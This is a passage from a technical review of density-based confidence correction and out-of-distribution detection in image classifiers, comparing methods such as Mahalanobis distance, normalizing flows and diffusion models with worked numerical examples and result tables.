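Bui and Liu acknowledge that their method is slower to train than a plain network, though it takes less computation than a deep ensemble. An ensemble of four takes about four times as much computation to train as one network, but its members can train independently on separate machines. Users who already have a trained network can skip the penalty and do only the last two stages, but they lose the accuracy and calibration that the penalty provides. Density-Aware Calibration only requires running the training images, or a sample of them, through the network once and fitting a few weights.

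### When a single pass matters

A single-pass method has the clearest advantage on one small device that handles images as they arrive, such as a camera in a vehicle. At four bytes per parameter, the CIFAR-10 network takes up 146 MB and an ensemble of four takes up 584 MB, which may not fit in the device's memory. Bui and Liu found the largest differences in speed on the oldest of the three graphics cards they tested.

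The four members of an ensemble can run at the same time on four processors and answer about as quickly as one network, but they still use four times the computation and energy. A hospital that classifies a few hundred scans a day could easily afford this, but it would quadruple the computing bill for a service that processes billions of photographs.

Ensemble members can also share most of the network. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) builds an ensemble for text by training three classifiers on top of one pretrained language model, which raised accuracy from 92.55% to 93% and improved OOD detection. If the shared part is identical for all three, it needs to run only once per input, so the ensemble needs little more computation than a single-pass method.

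*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* recommends comparing methods at equal computation where possible, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from the extra computation used to train them. For a density method, an equal comparison with an ensemble of four networks uses a single larger network, with temperature scaling and the density correction, that takes as long to train and run as the four together.

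## Why density alone cannot identify out-of-distribution inputs

A density correction lowers confidence wherever training examples are sparse. Even with the exact density, it can wrongly lower confidence for ordinary but rare inputs and fail to lower it for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in dense regions. Distinguishing ordinary inputs from OOD ones also requires some information about where OOD inputs tend to lie.

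### Density is half of a ratio

Write p_in(x) for the density of in-distribution inputs at x and p_out(x) for the density of OOD inputs. As Meinke and Hein's formula shows, if the overall share of OOD inputs is fixed, the probability that x is OOD depends on x only through the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that p_in alone generally tells us nothing about this ratio. In their example, both distributions are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. The in-distribution mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2. If half of the inputs are OOD, the probabilities are:

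| Input x | p_in(x) | p_out(x) | Probability that x is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.88 |

The inputs −2 and 2 have the same training-data density, so a density-based detector must treat them alike, even though −2 is almost certainly in-distribution and 2 is probably OOD. Over the whole example, ranking inputs by low density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by the ratio gives 0.921, the best possible result given how much the two distributions overlap.

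The street classifier has the same problem with a vintage car and a bicycle whose features lie in equally sparse regions of the training data. Many more OOD photographs have features near the bicycle's, but density does not reflect this difference.

### When density is enough

The usual reply is to make an assumption about p_out. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed measuring how novel an input is as a guide to how far to trust a network's output. His method flags inputs whose density is below a threshold. This is the best possible rule if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the result to AUROC:

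1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, ranking inputs by p_out / p_in catches the most OOD inputs at every rate of false alarms.
2. If OOD inputs are uniform, p_out is a constant c, and the ratio is c / p_in.
3. This ratio rises whenever p_in falls, so ranking by low density gives the same order as ranking by the ratio, and no other score can have a higher AUROC.

A uniform OOD distribution is sufficient, but not necessary, for the ratio of OOD density to p_in to rise as p_in falls. The ratio also rises this way if in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and OOD inputs follow one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2. If the OOD standard deviation is 0.5, however, the ratio is highest at the centre, where p_in is also highest. Ranking by low density then gives an AUROC of 0.295, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

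Whether it is reasonable to assume that out-of-distribution inputs are spread uniformly depends on the space. In pixel space, an image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like static, so the assumption suits detecting static but not detecting bicycles. The assumption is more plausible in feature space, where the network has discarded most of the pixel noise and an unfamiliar object could land in many places. Even there, images of trams are likely to cluster near images of buses instead of spreading out evenly.

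### Density depends on the coordinates

A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. Density is probability divided by volume, and a change of coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others.

Suppose a pixel's brightness x ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2(1 − x), so dark pixels are more common. An image file stores z = √x instead, as many image formats approximately do. The density of z is the density of x divided by the local stretch, dz/dx = 1/(2√x).

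| Pixel | Brightness x | Density of x | Stretch dz/dx | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Pixel A has a higher density than pixel B when we measure density over brightness, but a lower density when we measure it over the values stored in the file. The pixels and the information about them are the same in both cases.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that an invertible change of coordinates should not affect whether something counts as an anomaly, at least given unlimited data and a perfect model. They prove that density can violate this principle, because a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal everywhere. In one dimension, replacing each value with the share of the data below it does this. Another change, which alters only one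 coordinate, can give the points almost any chosen densities.

Fixing the overall distribution in advance, for example by mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, doesn't help. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

They also built an example with ordinary pixel colours, in which nearly all the pixels were shades of black and about one in 1,000 was white. The black pixels were spread over 1,000 times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so both groups had about the same density. A density threshold would not pick out the white pixels, although a human viewer would see them as the obvious anomalies.

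These constructions show that the success of density depends on the features, and that a more accurate density estimate can't make up for bad ones. They don't show that density will fail on a given network, because nobody designs features to mislead a density estimator. Unlike density alone, the ratio p_out / p_in is unaffected by a change of coordinates, which divides both densities by the same number at each point.

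Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates can always make the distribution of OOD inputs uniform. For well-behaved distributions, Le Lan and Dinh's method for flattening a density does this when applied to p_out. But the method requires knowing p_out, and the density of in-distribution inputs in the new coordinates is p_in / p_out. Finding the right coordinates is therefore as hard as finding the ratio.

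### The densest point can be atypical

In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be very different from its samples. The scaling problem in Density-Softmax was an example of this. A standard Gaussian in 640 dimensions is densest at the origin, but its samples have squared lengths of about 640, so hardly any lie near the origin. The log density there is about 18 standard deviations above the average for its samples.

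A typicality test deals with this by flagging inputs whose log density is far from the average in either direction. For a batch of N inputs, the test accepts the batch if

| (average log density of the batch) − (average log density of the distribution) | ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance. The origin fails because its log density is far too high. Larger batches make the test more sensitive, since the average over 100 independent inputs varies only a tenth as much as a single log density. This is useful for noticing that a camera has changed, but less so for judging one photograph.

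*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also starts from the failure of likelihood thresholds to detect outliers. It proposes a new outlier test and argues from the test's success that this failure doesn't necessarily mean the density model is bad.

Li, Lu and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. The test above in effect measures the length of the vector. One could instead measure the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for this Gaussian, and the origin would then be perfectly typical. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has a squared length of exactly 640, so it passes the length test, but its average coordinate is 25 standard deviations too high. Because the typicality test uses density, its result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, every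 input passes.

### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

The best-known failure of density in practice comes from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, then measured the likelihood of images of house numbers under that model. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 pixel values, the likelihood of a typical house number is about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

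A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to the clothing, and two other kinds of image model showed the same pattern. Averaging five flows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either, because the gap in likelihood was present throughout training. But the effect runs only one way, as a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

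Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to how much pixel values vary. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a simplified flow that expands or shrinks volume equally for every input, an approximate calculation predicts higher likelihoods for house numbers than for the photographs, whatever the flow's parameters. As predicted, lowering the contrast of images raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow.

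A small difference in spread has a large effect on density in high dimensions. Suppose in-distribution images follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and OOD images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9. Under the in-distribution Gaussian, the average log density of the OOD images is 292 higher, which is more than seven standard deviations of the in-distribution values. Nearly every OOD image would therefore have a higher density than nearly every in-distribution image.

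The model's architecture also matters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in any set of images. Changing the design of the coupling layers led the flows to learn more about the images' content and improved detection. Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, because models without them fail too.

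Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would also fail. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to estimation error. If CIFAR-10 and house numbers don't overlap at all, the true CIFAR-10 density of a house number is zero, and a model that assigns it a higher density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the two distributions overlap. That is true, but overlap alone does not make the true density of a house number high. Estimation error is therefore a plausible cause of the failure on this pair of datasets, although removing it would not guarantee detection in general.

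Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how such a large error can persist through training. They start by asking why these models never generate the OOD images to which they give such high likelihoods. They answer that a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

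Their illustration is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The in-distribution one is a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The OOD one is a needle, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and has only a small share δ of the probability. The needle has the higher peak density when ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in ten million, the needle's peak density is ten times the sheet's, although the model would generate a point from the needle only once in a million samples. Removing the needle would hardly change the likelihood of the training data, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to remove it.

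This also explains why the failure is one-way. Simple images vary in fewer independent directions, so they occupy a lower-dimensional region. It doesn't explain why the model places a thin region of high density where the house numbers are, but Kamkari and colleagues think that Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about pixel correlations does.

### Remedies for pixel likelihoods

Kamkari and colleagues accept an input as in-distribution only if it has a high likelihood and a high local intrinsic dimension. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the model's density extends around the input. They report that this test matches or beats the best earlier methods built on the same models.

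Most other remedies compare the likelihood with a second quantity. One subtracts the number of bits that an image compressor needs from the number implied by the model, to cancel the advantage of simple images. Another divides the likelihood by that of a background model. A third, likelihood regret, measures how much the likelihood improves when part of the model is refitted to the single input. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares them with its own method, which makes special use of the fine detail in images during training. The table gives AUROCs for a model trained on pictures of clothing, with averages over all eight OOD datasets in the comparison:

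| OOD images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood regret | Frequency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.932 | 0.864 | 0.961 | 0.909 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.546 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.508 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Average of eight | 0.847 | 0.797 | 0.908 | 0.993 | 0.973 |

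The complexity correction solves the problem with handwritten digits, but it detects scenes and noise no better than chance, and its average performance is lower than that of the plain likelihood. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a compressor implies a distribution in which simple images are common. Subtracting the compressor's bit count therefore amounts to using that distribution as p_out in the density ratio. This helps detect digits but hurts detection of noise, because the compressor's distribution also gives noise a very low probability.

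Likelihood regret did best here, with no AUROC below 0.96. But it refits part of the model for each input, which takes much more computation than a single pass, so it would be a poor fit for methods where density correction is meant to take little computation.

### Learning from in-distribution data alone

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which OOD distributions matter, so a better algorithm cannot remove the need to choose p_out. In the one-dimensional example, an adversary could exploit any fixed score. If the score flags inputs far from 0, the adversary places the OOD inputs close to 0.

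Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study whether OOD detection can be learned. Roughly, it is learnable if some algorithm, given only in-distribution examples, approaches the lowest error that its class of rules allows as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do so for every combination of in-distribution and OOD data under consideration.

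They find a condition that learnability requires. For any share α of OOD inputs, the lowest possible error on the mixture must equal

(1 − α) · (lowest error on in-distribution inputs alone) + α · (lowest error on OOD inputs alone).

The two Gaussians with means 0 and 2 violate this condition. Accepting every input gives no errors on in-distribution inputs alone, and rejecting every input gives none on OOD inputs alone, so the formula gives an error of zero. But with α = 0.5, even the best rule, which rejects inputs above 1, is wrong 16% of the time. With α = 0.1, the best threshold is 2.1. The training data contain no information about α, so no algorithm can learn a rule that is best for both mixtures.

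Fang and colleagues derive several impossibility theorems from this condition, each for a particular setting. They note that some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice, and offer theoretical support for some existing detection methods. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every allowed kind of OOD input, but a detector could still work well on the photographs a particular camera is likely to take.

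Some of the pessimism also comes from a strict definition of learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples must be enough for every problem in the class, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the problem. Suppose in-distribution inputs fill alternate stripes of a plane and OOD inputs fill the stripes between them. Enough examples will reveal the pattern for any given stripe width, but no single number is enough for all widths. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive under the weaker definition, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. However, a user who doesn't know the stripe width also doesn't know whether there are enough examples.

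### Better density models can detect worse

A model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting OOD inputs, which should not happen if density is the right score. Li, Lu and colleagues found this in the features of a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They started with the Gaussians that the Mahalanobis method fits to each class, then gradually replaced the shared covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. Detection of images from classes outside ImageNet steadily improved as the fit to in-distribution data worsened.

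They found a less regular pattern in normalizing flows of different sizes trained on photographs of celebrities, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The flows with the worst fit were poor at detecting the OOD images. Detection improved with better fit up to a point, then declined.

The example with two Gaussians shows how a worse model can win. The correct in-distribution model has a mean of 0. Moving the mean to −1 makes the fit worse but raises the densities on the left and lowers them on the right, where the OOD inputs are:

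| Mean of the density model | AUROC, OOD inputs centred at 2 | AUROC, OOD inputs centred at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 (wrong) | 0.919 | 0.50 |

The wrong model does better on one side because its error happens to approximate the ratio, and it does worse on the other. The same may be true of the identity matrix. Li, Lu and colleagues tested it in this experiment on one network and one kind of OOD data, so they give little reason to prefer the identity matrix in general. The result is still a good reason not to choose a density model by its likelihood alone.

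A density model can also accurately capture distinctions that don't help detect OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed. An accurate model will therefore assign dogs a much lower density than cats, but this difference doesn't help detect that a horse is OOD. They conclude that the density should describe only the attributes that separate in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. Those attributes again depend on the OOD inputs.

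### Density in a learned feature space

Järve and colleagues tested whether density works better on features than on pixels. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, on the last-hidden-layer features of 18-layer residual networks. Such a model can map an input's features step by step to a point in a standard Gaussian. As with a normalizing flow, the log density of the features is the log density of that endpoint plus a volume term. They scored inputs by this full density and, separately, by the endpoint's density alone.

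Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for near-OOD data, then for far-OOD data. The Gaussian does not model correlations between features.

| Training data | Full density | Endpoint only | Gaussian | Nearest neighbours | Temperature-scaled softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.881 / 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.809 / 0.787 |
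| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.591 / 0.711 | 0.709 / 0.772 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.837 / 0.908 |

The reversal found in pixel space disappeared when density was computed on features. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the full density separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.933, which supports the view that features make density more useful. However, nearest neighbours beat both density scores in every comparison, and on near-OOD data the temperature-scaled softmax beat the full density on all three datasets.

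On ImageNet, the full density performed close to chance on near-OOD data, and even the simple Gaussian did better. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or badly tuned for 200 classes. It had already taken about 19 hours to train on one graphics card, while the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

On the two CIFAR datasets, the diffusion model clearly beat the Gaussian and two other simple estimators, and Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This result fits the first half of the pattern that Li, Lu and colleagues saw in flows, where moving from a bad fit to a decent one helped, but it doesn't show that improving the fit further would keep helping.

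The endpoint score leaves out the volume term, so it is not the density of the features, yet it beat the full density in four of the six comparisons. Nalisnick and colleagues saw a similar effect when they modeled pixels. In their original flow, house numbers had slightly lower endpoint densities than CIFAR-10 photographs, which is the desired order, but the volume term reversed it. Leaving the term out does not always fix the problem, though, because their simplified flow had the same volume term for every image and still gave house numbers the higher likelihood.

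### Diffusion paths instead of likelihoods

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, give up likelihoods altogether. They use one diffusion model, trained on small photographs of celebrities, for every detection task:

1. Add increasing amounts of noise to an image, and record the noise that the model predicts at each level.
2. Add up the squares of all the predictions. This is the path energy.
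3. Add up the squared changes in the predictions from one level to the next. This is the dynamics energy.
4. Compute the same two numbers for about 100 in-distribution reference images, and score the new image by its distance from them.

The predictions should be small and change smoothly for familiar images, and be large and erratic for unfamiliar ones. Over 12 pairs of datasets, the average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.580 for likelihood. That comparison is unfair, because the likelihood model was trained only on CIFAR-10, and in eight of the pairs the in-distribution data were images of house numbers or celebrities. On the other four pairs, where CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data, the averages were 0.84 and 0.43. DiffPath, an earlier method that also uses diffusion paths, averaged 0.83 on these four.

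Most of the advantage came from OOD data that look very different from CIFAR-10. On house numbers, the likelihood scored 0.046 and the new method scored 0.951. That is only slightly above the 0.933 that Järve and colleagues got from feature density. On CIFAR-100, the new method scored 0.547, close to guessing, although another part of the paper gives 0.774 for the same pair of datasets.

The method is also closer to density estimation than its title suggests. If d_i is the distance from the new image to reference image i, its score is

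−T · log(e^(−d₁/T) + e^(−d₂/T) + …), with T = 0.5.

The sum inside the logarithm is, up to a constant factor, a kernel density estimate built from the reference images, so the score is high where those images are sparse, as in other density methods. The difference is that the space now has two dimensions, in which house numbers lie far from CIFAR-10 photographs but CIFAR-100 photographs do not.

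## When the density signal misses or misfires

A density score misses an input when the density is high but the network is likely to be wrong, and misfires when the density is low but the network is right. Both errors happen in trained classifiers, and a better density estimator often would not prevent them.

### A dog among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified about 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated these from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two main directions of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

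This is feature collapse in a real network. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and a dog has both, so the network represents a dog much like a cat. A density correction would therefore leave its confidence that the dog is a cat almost unchanged.

The softmax can't correct this, because the network computes its logits from the same features. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

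### How much of the error comes from the features

To measure how often the features are at fault, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features from labeled in-distribution and OOD images. They tested it on held-out images from the same sources. A real detector has no such OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle estimates the best result the features allow.

They did this for four ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets: textures, wildlife photographs and ImageNet-OOD. The last is a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 new classes, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, selected to look as much like ordinary ImageNet photographs as possible. The oracle allowed them to split the error of Mahalanobis distance, meaning 1 minus its AUROC, into parts:

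- Indistinguishable features account for the oracle's own error.
- Irrelevant features account for the improvement when Mahalanobis distance uses only selected directions. These are the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the in-distribution and OOD features together vary most, whichever number gives the highest AUROC.
- Other causes account for the rest.

Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.70, which rises to 0.82 with selected directions, and the oracle reaches 0.90. The total error is 0.30, the gap between 0.70 and a perfect AUROC of 1. Indistinguishable features account for 0.10 of that error (the gap between the oracle and a perfect score), irrelevant features for 0.12 (the improvement from selecting directions), and other causes for the remaining 0.08.

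In the experiments, selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

Irrelevant directions can make OOD inputs much harder to detect. Suppose the in-distribution features follow a standard Gaussian in 640 dimensions, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of five standard deviations in one direction. The shift adds 25 to the squared distance from the mean, which for in-distribution inputs averages 640 with a standard deviation of about 36. The AUROC is therefore only about 0.69. If the detector used just 32 directions, including the shifted one, the in-distribution squared distance would average 32 with a standard deviation of 8, and the AUROC would be about 0.95.

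Li, Lu and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier. If OOD features lay in the middle of a ring of in-distribution features, nearest-neighbour distance could separate the two groups even though no straight boundary could. But a linear classifier is already quite powerful when it has hundreds or thousands of features.

### Why the useful directions do not transfer

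Selecting directions with one OOD dataset and reusing them can make detection worse on other kinds of OOD input. Li, Lu and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to select 32 directions for a small vision transformer. These directions improved detection on that dataset but made it considerably worse on textures and wildlife. A photograph of a capacitor and a close-up of striped cloth differ from the training photographs in different ways, and the training data alone do not show which differences will matter.

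Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They derive the transformation of the features that best separates in-distribution data from an assumed OOD distribution, and find that the best transformation depends on the distribution assumed. For example, clipping large activations suits noisy OOD data, while removing small ones suits OOD data with more extreme values. A single transformation may still work well in general, since one they derived this way ranked in the top three of 21 methods on every dataset and network they tested.

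Giving the classifier an extra class for unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

They also trained a network to assign equal probability to every class on a broad collection of outside images. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on shifted images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. This remedy can therefore harm the predictions that a confidence correction is supposed to preserve.

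### What scale changes

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, including some that happen to distinguish new classes. Li, Lu and colleagues compared twelve networks, from an 18-layer residual network to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images. Softmax confidence became better at detecting new classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the smallest network also accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images, while the largest accepted 56%.

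The features improved too, but very slowly. Even for the largest network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. The best of six practical detection methods always did worse than the oracle, and selecting the relevant directions recovered much of the difference. At this scale, then, the main problem in detection is still identifying which features to use.

Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from having seen the "new" classes before. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better than others of similar accuracy at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet-21K.

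Combining scores doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD.

### Red ink and black ink

A detector can also miss something plainly visible. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks. They then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink on the skin. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the colour of the lesions, than for black ink. One would expect the opposite, since black ink looks less like anything in the training data.

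Most of the 40 detection methods tested performed worse on dissimilar colours. AUROC dropped by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods, but only 1.5 points for methods based on the network's output.

An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that which anomalies a network detects best depends on the features it has learned to use. Networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, detected bright squares added to the image better than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

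Their explanation is that colour changes mostly move the features in directions where the training features already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. A shift of 6 units adds (6/0.5)² = 144 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only (6/3)² = 4 where it is 3. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar inks. They had identified these directions using pictures of colour charts, so directions found with one artefact can work for another when both differ from the training data in the same way.

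### Inputs altered to mislead

Someone can also make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested whether GPify, which multiplies softmax confidence by a likelihood percentile, could detect such images. The table gives AUROCs for images at three stages of alteration.

| Network | Just misclassified | Wrong with over 90% confidence | Wrong with over 99% confidence |
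|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.958 | 0.236 | 0.019 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.895 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Swin-B | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.926 |

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that their score's AUROC on EfficientNet fell to 1.89% for the most confidently misclassified images. This means the score almost always ranked an altered image as more trustworthy than a real one. Detection still mostly worked on the other three networks.

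The table shows results for the combined score, so the density itself may not have risen. On EfficientNet, GPify had detected new classes almost exactly as well as the softmax, which suggests that its percentile hardly varied between images. If so, the altered images scored highly because the softmax was over 99% confident and the density did too little to offset that confidence.

The good results on the other networks are also weaker evidence of security than they seem, because the alterations targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the density correction could try to mislead it too, and Smith and colleagues' work on collapsed features shows that very different images can have nearly the same features.

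### Rare but valid groups

Low density can simply mean that a group is rare. If the street classifier's training set includes only 30 vintage cars, the fiftieth nearest neighbour of a new vintage car has to be something else. Density-Aware Calibration with k = 50 would then use a large distance and lower the confidence, even if the network always recognises vintage cars.

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes the confusion between rare classes and OOD inputs to a severe lack of features for the rare classes. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, find that common classes can be confused with OOD inputs too. Their method adjusts temperature separately for each class. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues expect their flow to treat rare classes as low-density regions and lower the confidence there, but they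 haven't tested this.

How much a density score penalises rare groups depends on the estimator. Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean ignores how common each class is, so it doesn't penalise a class just for being rare. It can still penalise a rare subgroup within a class, such as vintage cars within "car". A normalizing flow does account for frequency, but the effect is small in high dimensions. Being 100 times rarer lowers the log density by 4.6, while the log density of ordinary inputs in a 640-dimensional Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 18. The larger problem is that a few examples are not enough to learn where a group's features lie.

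Xiong and colleagues found that most networks are more overconfident in sparse regions, so lowering confidence for rare inputs is often right. The correction misfires only for groups that the network handles well despite their rarity, and an average over all sparse inputs hides these groups. A hospital that refers uncertain cases to a specialist would needlessly refer more patients from such a group. Comparing confidence with accuracy separately for each known group would reveal the problem.

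### Harmless shifts

Classifiers cope well with many changes in their inputs, but those changes can still lower a detection score. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a 50-layer residual network classified an ostrich photograph correctly with nearly 100% confidence. After they zoomed in, the network still classified it correctly, with 98% confidence. One detection score that combines features and logits ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but ranked the zoomed version above only 62%.

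They also compared scores across 13 networks, using photographs and sketches of the ImageNet classes. The AUROC in the table's first two columns measures how well a score separates known classes from new ones. In the last two columns, it measures how well the score separates correct predictions from all the others, including every prediction on a new class.

| Score | Known photographs against new classes | Known sketches against new classes | Correct against incorrect, photographs | Correct against incorrect, sketches |
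|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 | 0.768 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 | 0.510 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 | 0.472 |

A sketch of a known class was farther from the training data than a photograph of a new class in about 74% of pairs, measured by nearest-neighbour distance. Networks do misclassify many sketches, but the last column shows that distance did not identify which ones. The tests predate the normalised version of Mahalanobis distance that Müller and Hein recommend, which might have done better.

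Some of this sensitivity to style doesn't come from training. Yang and colleagues applied the detectors to networks with random weights, which have no training distribution. The detectors still tended to flag blurry images as OOD and accept noisy ones. On ImageNet-OOD, the same detectors did no better than guessing.

The problem also arises outside images. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained models that classify rows of a table, such as medical or financial records. They tested whether various monitors raised an alarm on batches of 128 inputs, with each threshold set to allow a 5% false-alarm rate when nothing had changed. They counted a shift as harmless if accuracy fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points.

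On one income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet monitors based on nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence all raised an alarm on nearly every batch. The nearest-neighbour monitor did this on five of the seven harmless shifts. But on CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points, it raised an alarm on only 10% of batches.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no monitor that uses only features can track harm perfectly. If the correct label for each input stays the same, accuracy changes only when more or fewer inputs fall in the region where the model makes mistakes, but a feature-based monitor reacts to changes everywhere. Suppose the street classifier's only weakness is small trucks. If red cars become twice as common at the expense of blue ones, the distribution changes but accuracy doesn't, whereas accuracy falls if small trucks become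 twice as common. Without labels, a monitor can't distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one.

Their own monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new batch, then measures how well the retrained model still performs on familiar labelled examples. It raised no false alarms on the harmless shift in the income data, but almost always raised them on two of the other harmless shifts.

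### When the correct labels change

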